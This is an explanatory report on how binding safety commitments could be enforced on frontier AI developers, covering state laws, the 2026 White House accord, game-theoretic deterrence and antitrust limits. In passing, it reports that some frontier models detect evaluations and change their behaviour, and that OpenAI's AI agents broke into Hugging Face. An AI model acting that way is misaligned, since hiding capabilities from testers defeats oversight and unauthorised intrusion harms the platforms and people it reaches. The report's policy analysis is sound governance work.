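# Enforcing binding commitments on frontier AI developers where no agreed rules exist

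## What makes a commitment binding, and which rules are missing?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Such models can write, program, analyse data and do many other kinds of work. American examples of these developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Frontier developers have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect trained models from theft and, in some cases, to pause development if the safeguards are not ready in time. Many of these promises appear in a safety framework, a developer's own published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, found that twelve companies published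 or updated a framework in 2025. It also found that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

Enforcement means detecting a breach and imposing a penalty or a court order on whoever committed it. This is difficult for frontier AI because no common body of law obliges every developer to keep its word, and because much of what developers promise to do happens out of public sight. Developers also compete, so a company that keeps an expensive promise can lose ground to one that does not.

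Legislators have needed a more precise definition of "frontier" than the general one. California's SB 53, a transparency law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, but it lets a company work out before training whether the law will cover it. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year from 2027, it must consider both that advantage and whether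 outsiders could verify who is covered.

### Voluntary, politically agreed and legally binding promises

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. A commitment is binding if breaking it brings a consequence that the company cannot cancel on its own. A commitment can be both. For example, nobody forces a company to sign a supply contract, but once it has signed, the customer can sue if it breaks the contract. A safety framework usually isn't binding because the company that wrote it can rewrite it and, where no statute covers the issue, hardly anyone else has clear standing to object.

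A politically agreed promise is one that a company makes with a government or in front of one. A company that breaks it may lose goodwill with officials, which can matter a lot if it needs permits or public contracts, but no court or agency can act on the breach itself. One example is the White House accord of September 2026, reported in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called it "morally binding", but according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it carries no penalties and names no supervising agency.

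### What a binding rule needs

A rule that binds needs a duty stated so that others can recognise a breach, someone able to check, a consequence, and an authority that the promiser cannot dismiss. The wording of the duty comes first, because the rest depends on it. Consider two invented sentences:

> The company should arrange independent testing of its most capable models.

> By 1 March 2027, the company shall deliver to the regulator a certificate in which Auditor A confirms that it has tested Model M under Protocol P.

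Nothing a company does or fails to do would breach the first sentence. A company that has arranged nothing by March can say that it still intends to, or that it agrees testing would be desirable but circumstances did not allow it, and both replies fit the text. Under the second sentence, an official with no technical training can establish a breach on 2 March by checking whether the certificate has arrived. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US committee that screens foreign investment, made this point about the White House accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Martin wrote that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from an agreement, because nothing could show such words to be false.

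Many of developers' promises are conditional, which makes them harder to draft. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes the usual form as an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. The primer's main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

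This is a serious attempt at a duty, but an outsider cannot yet judge whether "substantial chance", "reliably" or "highly unlikely" applies in a given case. Somebody has to replace these terms with a test and a pass mark. Evaluators cannot run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help. They can substitute harmless laboratory tasks, but these are slow and expensive, and in 2024 evaluators mostly asked the model questions about biology and chemistry that were easier than the task of concern. Poor answers are some evidence that the model is not dangerous in this respect. Good answers are weaker evidence that it is dangerous, since it may have memorised similar material, but the drafter must still decide whether they trigger the duty. Carnegie proposes a buffer, which would require safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near,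 rather than only when it has plainly arrived.

The company frameworks of that period varied in how specific their commitments were. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards but decided case by case which safeguard went with which level, so it was not committed to any particular safeguard at a given level. OpenAI had a clearer rule that it would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after mitigation. Anyone who can see and trust the scores can recognise a breach of that rule.

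Verification is checking by someone other than the promiser, and it requires both access and skill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI against three conditions for accountability drawn from political theory: the conduct must be observable, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Software that estimates the risk of reoffending for American courts fails the first condition. Reviewers with statistical training could assess the best-known tool, but its maker denies them access by claiming trade secrets. The US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices meets all three conditions, since the agency reviews devices before sale, hears advisory committees in public and can order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are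 one analyst's judgement, though the contrast between these cases is hard to dispute.

Some recent frontier models detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and in Rost's view even full access to the weights and training logs does not resolve this. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. An honest auditor could therefore be mistaken when signing the certificate in the second invented sentence.

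The consequence may be a fine, a court order or the loss of a licence, and it has to come from a body that the company does not control. An auditor whom the company hires and can replace can check compliance, but has no power over the company beyond issuing an unfavourable report. A committee of the company's own board has somewhat more power, but the board can reorganise it. Statutes can also leave a duty without a penalty. In AGORA's text of SB 53, every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report would breach its legal duty but face no fine under the act.

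### The test for agreements with CFIUS

American law already has a test for whether officials may rely on a promise negotiated with a company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks, and it can let a risky deal proceed on conditions. By statute, the committee may enter into such an agreement only if it determines that the terms resolve the security concern. It considers whether the agreement is reasonably calculated to be effective, to allow for compliance "in an appropriately verifiable way", and to enable effective monitoring and enforcement. Martin shortens these criteria to effective, verifiable, and monitorable and enforceable, and treats them all as mandatory, as does CFIUS in its own account of its powers. The statute, however, lists them as factors for the committee to consider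 when deciding whether the terms resolve the security concern.

Verifiability, monitoring and enforcement closely match the needs set out above. Effectiveness is an additional requirement, because a binding rule can still be useless. If Protocol P tests for the wrong thing, the company can deliver its certificate on time every year and the danger will remain.

The statute also requires officials to keep a plan for each agreement that identifies who monitors compliance, by what means and how often, whether an independent monitor takes part, and what officials will do if the company fails to cooperate. Any independent monitor must not owe a fiduciary duty to the parties. CFIUS describes on-site inspections and security officers inside the company, and it expects those officers to be available to meet officials without other company representatives present. If the company defaults, the committee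 can impose penalties, reopen its review, require the company to submit later deals for examination over the next five years, or ask a court for an injunction. The agreement binds the company's successors, and the company cannot end it early. It lasts until it expires on its own terms or the committee ends it "in its sole discretion".

The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2024 that the committee had no documented committee-wide process for deciding on enforcement actions. Officials told the GAO that this had made it difficult to respond to certain violations. The committee also covers only transactions with a foreign investor. Most promises by frontier developers can therefore be compared against the test, but no one currently has the power to enforce it on them.

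### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that a company would gain an amount *G* by breaking a promise, for instance by releasing a model months before it has finished the safety tests. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects the breach and the penalty follows, and let *F* be the size of the penalty. The breach brings in *G* for certain and costs *F* with probability *p*, so its expected value to the company is *G* − *pF*. The company has no financial reason to break the promise when

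*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

To deter a breach, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must at least equal the gain from the breach. If the gain is $500 million and the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must be at least $500 million ÷ 0.5, or $1 billion. If the chance of detection is only 10%, the penalty must be at least $5 billion. Better verification therefore reduces the penalty needed.

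The maximum penalties in American state law are far below this. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so a court would have to find 1,000 violations, each at the maximum, to reach $1 billion. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the governor's announcement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, so reaching $1 billion there would take 334 violations at the maximum. Illinois has the same limits, as EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* reports. Martin cites a leaked filing that put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, or about $1 million every two hours.

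The inequality is simplified in that it assumes the company estimates the odds objectively and can pay. A firm with $200 million in assets can lose no more to a $1 billion fine than to a $200 million one, and some of the accidents that worry safety researchers would cost more than any company owns. But *F* should include all the costs of a breach, such as lost customers and investor lawsuits, and these may well exceed the statutory fine. A court injunction that stops the release in time removes *G* from the other side of the inequality, so the size of the fine matters much less.

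### Which rules are missing in December 2026

Frontier AI developers are already subject to some laws, but as of December 2026 the United States has no comprehensive federal statute governing them, and no treaty limits frontier development.

The FRONTIER Act, the most prominent of the bills in Congress, dates from July 2026. It would make developers publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, one of its two authors was still reworking the text and the other had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November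 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, does not create binding rules either, because its scheme for giving the government access to models for thirty days before release is voluntary (Atlantic Council, *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*).

There are even fewer agreed rules between states. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argued in October that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to obtain a mutual agreement on the pace of AI development. The two governments have not yet reached one.

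Enforceable duties exist outside US federal law, in state laws and the European Union's AI Act. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A few duties in Illinois start on that date too, but its requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and annual outside audits start in 2028, according to the National Law Review. These laws differ in scope, and such a law may do little to limit development. California's, for example, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developer chooses the danger thresholds and does not need permission under the act to train or release a model.

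| Instrument | Whom it binds | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own safety framework | No one, unless a statute adds a duty to follow it | None from the framework itself |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatory companies, politically only | None in law |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No developer; early access is voluntary | None for declining |
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers; only the Attorney General can sue |
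| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU | Fines from the European Commission |
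| Comprehensive US federal statute | No one; Congress has only bills | None |
| Treaty limiting frontier development | No state | None |

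## Why do developers' voluntary promises give way?

A developer that keeps an expensive safety promise bears the cost alone, while much of the benefit goes to others. Its competitors share in the public trust that careful companies earn, and they can catch up while the promise delays it. Wildeford described this as a prisoner's dilemma in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had.

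### The promise as a game

Suppose companies A and B have each promised to finish a set of safety tests before releasing a model. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the promise. The payoffs below are invented units of profit, with A's first.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

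If both companies keep the promise, they share the market and a good reputation. If only one breaks it, that company releases early and takes most customers. If both break it, neither gains a lead and the public trusts both less.

If company B keeps the promise, company A earns 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks the promise, A earns 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A earns more by breaking the promise in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both break it and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3. Even if A's managers sincerely want the tests, they may conclude that if only A kept the promise, it would lose customers and B's untested model would still reach the public.

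Breaking the promise gains a company at most 2 units, so an expected outside penalty of 2 or more would meet the deterrence condition set out earlier, and both companies would keep the promise even in a single round. A purely voluntary promise carries no such penalty, so only the companies' future dealings with each other could sustain it.

Developers do meet repeatedly, since they release new models every few months. Suppose that A and B each follow a simple rule: keep the promise until the other breaks it, then break it in every later round. Let *δ* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. An impatient company has a low *δ*, and so does a company that doubts there will be a next round. If A always keeps the promise, it earns

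3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)

If A breaks the promise now, it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Keeping the promise is at least as profitable when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, or

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is the immediate gain from a breach, and the denominator is the payoff from a breach minus the payoff in each round after cooperation has collapsed. A company that values the next round at least half as much as the present one can therefore do at least as well by keeping its promise as by breaking it. Few firms discount next year's profits by half, so this condition looks easy to meet. Meeting it makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because if each company expects the other to break the promise, neither gains by keeping it alone, however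 patient they both are.

### Hidden breaches, large prizes and new entrants

The calculation assumes that B learns of a breach at once. Suppose instead that B discovers it with probability *q* in each round, and that A goes on breaking the promise in the meantime. A earns 5 per round until B finds out and 1 per round afterwards, so the value *V* of breaking the promise is

*V* = 5 + *δ* × [*q*/(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *q*) × *V*]

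Solving for *V* and requiring that 3/(1 − *δ*) be at least as large gives

*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*)

If discovery is certain, the threshold is 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.67 if the chance of discovery is 50% per round, and to 0.91 if the chance is 10%. Competitors can see when a company releases a model, but they can't easily see how thoroughly the company tested it or how well it guards the weights.

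A large prize for being first also raises the threshold. If a lone breach yields 9 instead of 5, the condition becomes *δ* ≥ (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, and at 21 it becomes *δ* ≥ 0.9. If the winner expected a permanent lead, it would have no later rounds to fear, and the companies would be back in the single-round game.

New entrants also weaken the promise. Suppose that in each round, with probability *e*, a newcomer arrives who has promised nothing, and everyone earns 1 from then on. Cooperation survives to the next round only with probability 1 − *e*, so the condition becomes *δ*(1 − *e*) ≥ 0.5. With a 30% chance of entry, *δ* must be at least 0.71. Above 50%, no company is patient enough to keep the promise, because the cooperation that a breach would destroy will probably end soon anyway. In an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that largely welcomes voluntary commitments,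 the main doubt about them is that today's signatories may not be the leading developers in the future.

There is some evidence of these pressures inside companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a *New York Times* report about OpenAI in the months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to emails that the newspaper saw, staff raised concerns about the security of the company's models, and executives called for faster testing. But companies sometimes hold back. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced it would not release its latest model, GPT 6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The payoffs in the table leave out the harm that a dangerous product can do to the company that sells it. Promises will therefore probably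 last where keeping them is cheap or good for business, and fail where keeping them is expensive and outsiders can't check.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House, the first large set of promises to a government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

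Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed whether the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the wording of the original document. They counted only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

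The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Membership may not be the cause, since the forum's members are also the largest developers and have more staff to write such documents.

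The scores differed even more between commitments. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but the company scores it lists fit the lower figure.) Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, overstates what the companies did, because those that made no audio or image models met the indicators without doing anything.

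One would expect this pattern from the game, but a low score does not prove a breach. Seven of the eight commitments did not require the companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Meta, for instance, may guard its weights well without saying so. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company published something for every indicator of weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of sexual exploitation. And the scores do not show whether a company would have acted differently without the commitments.

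The study therefore provides little evidence of how many promises the companies broke, but stronger evidence that the promises were written in a way that made them hard to check. Researchers read hundreds of documents and still could not establish whether most of the companies protect their most valuable files.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul. They included the main American developers and companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised "not to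 develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

Taken alone, that last promise is as strong as any that developers have made to governments. But the company sets the thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and its own staff judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken the promise to stop.

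The deadline for publishing a framework was much easier to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the summit in France. Ten of the original sixteen signatories are on the list. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai are not. Some of these may have published documents that METR does not count, and several were not competing at the frontier. Still, the Seoul text sets no consequence for missing the date, so even a company in plain breach would face only some embarrassment.

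The frameworks also differed on the promise to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere, which had signed the Seoul text, had neither. Each of the twelve frameworks contained a procedure for changing it.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards in time. It hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies and that governments would eventually turn them into law.

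In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. When it announced version 3 of the policy, it said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements without help. The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were racing ahead.

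Kaplan's reason corresponds to the top right cell of the table, where one company keeps the promise, the other breaks it, and the first earns nothing. There is also a safety argument for the change, which is that if the most careful developers stop, the less careful ones will set the pace and the standards. That argument may well be right, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back. A promise that lapses whenever rivals continue doesn't apply in those cases.

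*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported on a November statement whose signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers, at the Center for AI Safety, cited the February decision. This is a fair objection to Anthropic's reputation as the exception among developers, but it doesn't refute Kaplan's point that a lone pause might achieve little.

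A conditional promise could meet both concerns. Anthropic could promise to pause if named competitors did the same and an agreed auditor confirmed it. Anthropic would lose little if the others refused, and the promise would give them a reason to accept. Under the revised policy, according to *Time*, Anthropic would instead delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Because Anthropic's own leaders make both judgements, nobody else could easily recognise a breach.

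Google also withdrew its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It made the promise in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, and dropped it in early 2025. Wildeford recounts that Google cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford allows that the withdrawal may have been justified, but Google needed no one's permission.

### The White House accord of September 2026

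By mid-September 2026, the leaders of the biggest American developers were publicly calling for restraint. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Amodei wanted the government to regulate every American frontier developer and require transparency, outside audits and evaluators working permanently inside the companies. Altman agreed and promised to accept such evaluators, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right", according to Nautilus.

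Two weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which does not mention slowing down.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's opening statement, in which the signatories say they believe that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This makes each developer separately responsible and gives no responsibility to a regulator or to the group. The signatories then say that each company should put in place four layers of controls and audits.

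The first layer is "robust internal controls", under which a company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. This clause is the most closely tied to recent events, after the attack on Hugging Face. But the first layer includes no test for telling robust controls from weak ones, and Nautilus quotes two specialists in law and policy who criticise the loose wording and undefined terms.

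The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure problems are fixed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that many developers already had such teams. The clause does not give the team power to delay a release, so an executive could proceed despite its warning.

Under the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, this could add real verification, and it marked a change for an administration that had distrusted the groups best able to do the work. The clause was not new for Anthropic, OpenAI and other signatories, which had already promised outside evaluation. The National Law Review points out that it sets no auditor qualifications, independence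 standard or testing methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. The company can choose and pay its own auditor. The Cato Institute sees that freedom as an advantage because it avoids the delays of government licensing. This is a real advantage if auditors compete on credibility, but they may instead try to win business by pleasing the companies they assess.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which would receive reports from the internal team and the auditor and make sure the company dealt with any problems. Its directors could at least compare a warning from the auditor with management's plans. The text does not specify what they must do if the auditor finds something serious.

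The accord's verbs become firmer after the four layers. Connor Martin, in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, observes that "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. His reading is a little too dismissive, because the signatories also state near the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", referring to the controls and audits. Those words make it harder for a company to claim that it merely expressed an opinion, which would matter if someone tried to treat the accord as a public promise to customers. But they don't specify a date, a standard or a consequence.

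In the remaining clause, the signatories say that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they do not promise to support such a law. Duball reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters the agreement was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. When asked about enforcement, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers.

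Several important companies did not sign. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but are not signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

On 3 December the White House and the signatories added dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The Brazilian outlet TNOnline reports in *EUA* (2026) that the companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum.

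The deadlines are a considerable improvement on the September text because anyone with access to the facts can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. LaCasse calls them binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but also writes that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, would follow a missed deadline. They are not binding under the definition used here. A company could also meet every deadline with an inexperienced auditor and undemanding standards.

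### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies signed a British document, the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III had invited the participants to Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. According to LaCasse, the ten principles include human control over AI, protection of the environment, fairness, prudence and human dignity. Under the principles, developers are to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design".

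LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Even if they do, they would be hard to enforce, because a company and its critics could argue indefinitely about whether a model was prudent or honest by design. The principles bring in Microsoft, which had stayed out of the White House accord, and give employees and journalists something to quote. But they have no reported deadlines for checking compliance, which the accord has had since December.

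### Do voluntary promises prepare the way for law?

Defenders of voluntary commitments do not usually claim that such promises can last forever. Wildeford argues that they are an early stage in making good law. Legislators struggle to write rules for a technology whose risks and safeguards experts still understand poorly, and bad rules can persist for decades. Wildeford's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews have delayed clean energy projects for years. If companies try a practice first, legislators can see whether it works and what it costs before requiring it of everyone. Early airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations, and these standards later became the basis for federal regulation.

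A promise can also have legal effects before any new statute is passed. Once most companies in an industry follow a precaution, a court deciding whether another company was negligent may treat that precaution as part of reasonable care. A developer that signed nothing could therefore still be judged against common practice, which partly addresses the problem of new entrants. The Cato Institute notes that this would have to happen through court cases, which take time.

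Some evidence supports this defence. METR pairs passages from company frameworks with similar requirements in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both involve defining capability thresholds, which companies had been publishing since 2023. Crowell & Moring finds many of the accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress. The National Law Review suggests the accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as an agreement.

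Legislators have so far written some promises into law more readily than others. The frameworks that SB 53 requires, for example, need not include a promise to pause. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally before any American law required such a pause. If developers drop their most demanding promises first, legislators who wait for settled practice will find mostly easy ones to adopt.

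Wildeford concedes that speed is a further difficulty. Aviation had decades to turn practice into law, and engineers could learn from each crash, but AI capabilities change within months, and some of the feared accidents might leave little opportunity to learn. Wildeford concludes that governments may have to act earlier than usual and accept a greater risk of bad rules. Supporters of self-regulation may also see a need for government involvement. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with the government. Tom Wheeler is less hopeful, objecting in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of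 their own oversight.

### Can a company tie its own hands?

A company that distrusts its own future conduct can give power over its decisions to people who do not profit from breaking its promises. Anthropic attempted this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. OpenAI has a safety committee, whose current powers come largely from an agreement with state officials.

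*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes the arrangement set out in Anthropic's filing to go public. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic's seven founders hold that share through a company of their own, and they lose this control once fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days. Public shareholders therefore have very little power to replace the board with one that would put profit first.

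A chief executive who expects shareholders to revolt over a delayed release has a strong reason not to delay. The trust changes the payoffs by weakening that reason, because the directors can accept a lower profit without fearing that they will lose their seats. Trustees who have no shares to sell may also value the distant future more than ordinary investors do, which means a higher *δ* in the game.

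But Fortune reports that the trust can be amended, although it has no end date. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said most amendments would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. As a fail-safe, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified this by saying the arrangement was experimental. The justification is reasonable, since trustees can make mistakes and nobody elects them, but the fail-safe still lets shareholders overrule the trustees. If an amendment now goes to a shareholder vote, the founders' 50.1% would make them the most important voters.

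The trust also does not oblige the company to keep any particular promise. It was already in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. This does not show that the trust failed, because the trustees may have thought the change wise. But the trust protects the company's direction from outside investors much better than it protects a specific commitment from a change of mind by the company's own leaders. And it has no power over competitors, whose behaviour was the reason Anthropic gave for the change.

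### Agreements among rivals and antitrust law

If no company wants to pause alone, the companies could agree to pause together. A contract could specify what each must do, appoint an auditor and set a penalty of more than 2 units on the table's scale. Each company would then have a reason to keep its word. An industry body might police the agreement, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations polices safety at American nuclear plants.

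Antitrust law is an obstacle to developers agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement by competitors to release better products more slowly closely resembles one. A good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's rule that members could not bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Court did not accept the danger of competition itself as a defence. Courts are generally more lenient towards joint technical standards, which can help customers, so an agreement on how to test a model is legally safer for the companies than an agreement on when to release it.

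On 18 September 2026, before the companies had agreed on any pause, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that now includes xAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The difficulty for the plaintiffs is that competitors can hold and publish the same opinion without agreeing on anything. Musk's post saying that Amodei was right, for example, did not commit xAI to a date or a limit.

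The accord gave such plaintiffs something more concrete, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The White House's involvement does not remove the risk, because a president cannot suspend antitrust law by signing a voluntary document.

The companies disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. According to the Associated Press, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right about different kinds of talks. Two developers can exchange methods for detecting a model that hides its abilities, or each invite evaluators into its own offices, without restricting what either sells. They can't so easily discuss how many months each should wait before training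 its next model, which is where an agreement would be most valuable in the competition game.

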